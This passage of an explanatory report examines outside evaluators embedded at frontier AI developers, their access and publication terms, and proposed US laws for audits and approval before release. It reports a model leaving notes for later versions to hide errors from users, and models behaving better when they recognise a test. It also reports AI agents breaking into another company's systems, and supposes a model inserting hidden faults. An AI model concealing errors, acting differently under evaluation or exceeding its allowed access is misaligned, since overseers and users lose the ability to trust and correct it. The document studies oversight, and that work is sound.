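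While OpenAI was training an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the model began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI noticed this and published it, which is some evidence that its monitoring works. But the incident also makes it harder to assume that training does not encourage such behaviour.

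### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. For the 2025 sabotage report, METR read unredacted internal documents, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees. It also used its own estimates of the longest software tasks each model could complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person.

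In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic considered what might happen if its models automated research and development, which some researchers fear could make AI advance too fast for people to supervise. Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or its less capable models doing this was very low. In May, METR (2026) published two reviews of that argument, one of the original text and one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. According to the updated review, the reviewers had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public report and a draft of the company's internal review, and had received answers to more than two dozen questions. By comparison, the independent adviser on the Nimrod signed off the safety case without reading the contractor's reports.

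Such reviews also go out of date quickly, because an argument that Opus 4.6 cannot do something gives little assurance about its successor. METR published this review on 8 May, about a month after Anthropic had released a more powerful model, Mythos, to roughly 50 organisations.

A reviewer can also accept a developer's conclusion without accepting all of its reasoning. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method of an Anthropic risk report in October 2026 but still judged the risk to be low. This matters for the next model because, if the conclusion is right for reasons other than those in the report, the same method could still find low risk after the risk has risen.

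Reviewers who only read documents and ask questions can miss flaws, even when everyone answers honestly. METR says one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for security and for monitoring AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A written description of the systems would probably not have revealed these vulnerabilities.

A redacted review can still be useful to the public if someone who has seen the missing material says whether it matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR says in the report that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR on this, but they don't have to rely on the developers' word about what they left out.

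Nobody yet knows how well these reviews would work if METR concluded that a model was dangerous. A developer with a valuable model and a close competitor would then have far more reason to dispute the finding or look for a more lenient reviewer.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like that of an employee. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Public buyers face the same information asymmetry with their contractors.

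CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have office space and computers at Anthropic, and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears that architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share them when the need is great enough.

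Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing only the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic is also planning a middle tier of evaluators, who would see more and could publish without approval.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. METR will examine alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) and monitoring, concentrating on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will study the inner workings of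 models during training, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Its role is therefore closer to an engineering consultant's than an auditor's.

| Checker | Access | Control over publication | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of the company's own risk staff | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | None |
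| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve | None |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed claims, models, periods and staff | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | None |
| US agencies under the June 2026 order | Models that developers volunteer, for up to 30 days | Agencies keep the testing benchmarks classified | None |

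Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of assessors but judged that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the team. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's work would be narrower than METR's own proposal for such assessments. It replied that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Both companies are offering far more than the law requires, but OpenAI's assessors have less freedom to follow up unexpected findings.

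### Talking to staff

The restrictions on interviews may matter more than those on documents. Maintenance engineers and trials crews knew most about the dangers of the Nimrod and Ajax, but their knowledge did not reach decision-makers. At OpenAI, Apollo can talk freely only to employees the company has approved, although Apollo can suggest others. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, also objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

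Apollo cannot publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that it declined. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours and honest misunderstandings, but an employee with a complaint against a manager may have to rely on the company to confirm it. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on risk.

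### Redactions, delay and money

The terms on publication came out of hard bargaining. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (The Indian Express). Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. But information about how a developer trained a model can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of whether the model is safe.

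Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a security flaw, because publishing it early would help attackers. It is harder to justify when assessors find that a model behaves deceptively, since customers may be using the model without knowing about the problem.

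Independence also depends on money and future work. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A non-profit such as METR has less to gain from pleasing a developer than a consulting firm that may hope for other contracts. Anthropic also chose the AI business of one such firm, Accenture, as an evaluator. But even an evaluator that takes no payment needs to be invited back, and both developers choose their own evaluators.

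Anthropic compares its evaluators to the bank examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can restrict what the bank does, whereas METR can only publish its findings. The two groups also differ in size. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

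An earlier investigation supports Krell's concern. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days on site investigating. They had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to other AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that these agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

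### Proposals for approval before release

The White House has obtained further promises from developers through the Accord on Super Intelligence. On 3 December 2026, it announced that the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The promises are still voluntary. In September, a group of organisations including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) had urged senators to make audits compulsory, because voluntary audits cover only what the companies allow.

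Members of Congress have proposed several ways to do that, though none had become law by early December. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. In that version, the Commerce Department would license private organisations to assess developers, and the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not a formal sponsor of the revised version.

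*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised act with two newer proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ on who does the testing and what a model has to pass.

- The revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to verify safety and sets no binding federal standards.
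- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent organisations, but a developer would need approval before it released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would place government evaluators inside the companies. They would test models before a developer used them internally as well as before release, and the models would have to meet standards set by the government.

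The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the oversight that government engineers once had over satellites and spacecraft. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models become more capable. But most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed, and Hashim and colleagues consider this delay its biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing.

### Cost, delay and capture

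Critics say that compulsory checks would burden small firms and slow the industry. The July version of the FRONTIER Act partly addresses the concern about small firms. According to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would need a licensed assessor. The newsletter's stronger objection is that qualified assessors are scarce. It argues that if only three firms can inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months, the shortage has the same effect as a ban.

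How serious this would be depends on how long each review takes. Suppose five developers each release four major models a year, or 20 models in total, and each model needs a review. If each review takes six weeks, as Transluce's pilot did, one team can do about eight a year, so three teams would be enough. If each takes four months, as Apollo's will, the 20 reviews would require seven teams, or about 40 people at Apollo's team size. A government could afford either, but finding 40 people with the right skills would be harder, and few developers would willingly hold back a finished model for four months.

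In comments on a plan for compulsory testing before release, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. It added that, with roughly five frontier developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act prefer competing private verifiers. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which backs this approach, argued in a statement published by Capitol Releases that the technology changes too fast for fixed rules.

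Competition among verifiers could make safety checks less reliable if developers choose their own verifier. Suppose each of five verifiers has an independent 20% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model. A developer assigned one at random would get an unsafe model through 20% of the time, but one that could try all five and use the most favourable result would succeed 67% of the time. The July bill's conflict-of-interest rules for assessors and annual GAO review of the market might help, but having a public body assign the verifier would remove the problem more directly.

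A further worry is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it supervises. OpenAI has called for compulsory testing by CAISI, and The Decoder suggested that it probably had both genuine safety concerns and business reasons, since such rules would favour large, well-funded firms. Critics also accused Anthropic of self-interest over a leaked draft bill. One of them, Nathan Calvin, thought the bill set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model. One complaint is that developers want rules too strict for their rivals, and the other is that they want rules too weak to restrain themselves. A bill could have both faults if it demanded a lot of paperwork but gave officials little power to act on it.

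Letting developers choose their examiners also risks capture, though government staff in the earlier cases were susceptible to it too. The Starliner investigators found that NASA's managers had prioritised having a second supplier over technical rigour. Government evaluators would be independent of the developer, but they might not be independent of an administration that wanted a model released quickly.

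### How a frontier model differs from a contractor's product

The government is usually the only customer for a spy satellite, but AI developers have many other customers. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. The full $200 million would be 4% of annual revenue for a developer at the July bill's $5 billion threshold. The threat of losing a government contract is therefore weaker for AI developers. But agencies can often switch between models, so they may avoid the lock-in that left the Coast Guard and the Pentagon with one realistic supplier.

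A contract can specify how well a chatbot should summarise documents for an agency, but it gives officials no say over models that the developer sells to others or keeps for its own use. Many of the risks in the safety cases arise inside the company before anyone could buy the model, whereas a contractor's aircraft can do little harm to the public before someone flies it.

Without a contract, there may be no agreed specification. Under the July bill, auditors would check whether large developers followed the safety frameworks they wrote themselves. Licensed assessors would also judge whether the largest developers' frameworks were good enough. This second check is essential because a developer could otherwise pass by promising little, much as Boeing met a Chinook contract that asked for too little evidence.

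Assessors also learn less from access to an AI model's design. With the source code of a helicopter display, an assessor can trace why it shows a particular number. An AI model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, which researchers can so far interpret only in part. Evaluators therefore ask for training records, intermediate versions and the model's written reasoning. For the same reason, Goodfire's work on the inner workings of models could eventually be valuable to auditors as well as to OpenAI.

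The greatest technical difficulty is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, as Apollo and OpenAI found in earlier research. According to LiFO, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting that a conversation was artificial in about 13% of automated scenarios, and models tend to follow their rules more strictly when they suspect this. The model may have been suspicious more often, because the 13% counts only the cases where it gave some sign.

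Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and testers see no misbehaviour in 3,000 scenarios. Only the scenarios that the model did not recognise as tests give evidence about its behaviour in ordinary use.

| Scenarios the model recognises as tests | Scenarios that count | Highest rate of misbehaviour consistent with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.1% |
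| 13% | 2,610 | 0.11% |
| 90% | 300 | 1% |
| All | 0 | No limit |

If a model recognizes 13% of its tests and behaves well in those, the effect on the results is small. If it recognizes 90%, its true rate of bad behavior could be ten times what the tests seem to allow. A radiation detector could not recognize a test, so its makers had to prepare it for one, whereas a model may work out that it is being tested. Keeping the test items secret therefore helps less with models, and testers have to make their scenarios look like real work or study records of real use.

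AI models are also easier to test than military vehicles in some ways. The Army's testers could fire only a few shots at a loaded Bradley before it burned, but an evaluator can restore an identical copy of a model after every trial. Supporting a claim of one failure in a million would take three million runs. If each run cost ten cents, a figure invented for illustration, the total would be $300,000, less than the price of one of the new radiation monitors. The runs would still have to resemble real use, but cost would no longer be the main obstacle. Evaluators can also test versions saved during training to find out when an unwanted behavior first appeared, which is rarely possible with a finished machine.

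Developers also depend on their own products far more than most contractors do; BAE's engineers, for example, did not have to fly in the Nimrod. Calvin noted in his criticism of Anthropic that Claude now leads 26% of the company's AI development tasks. If a model like that inserted hidden faults or concealed its mistakes, the developer would be among the first to suffer, so it has a strong reason of its own to find out. But the same dependence makes it expensive to stop using a model that looks suspect, and a developer would bear only a fraction of the harm from a catastrophe.
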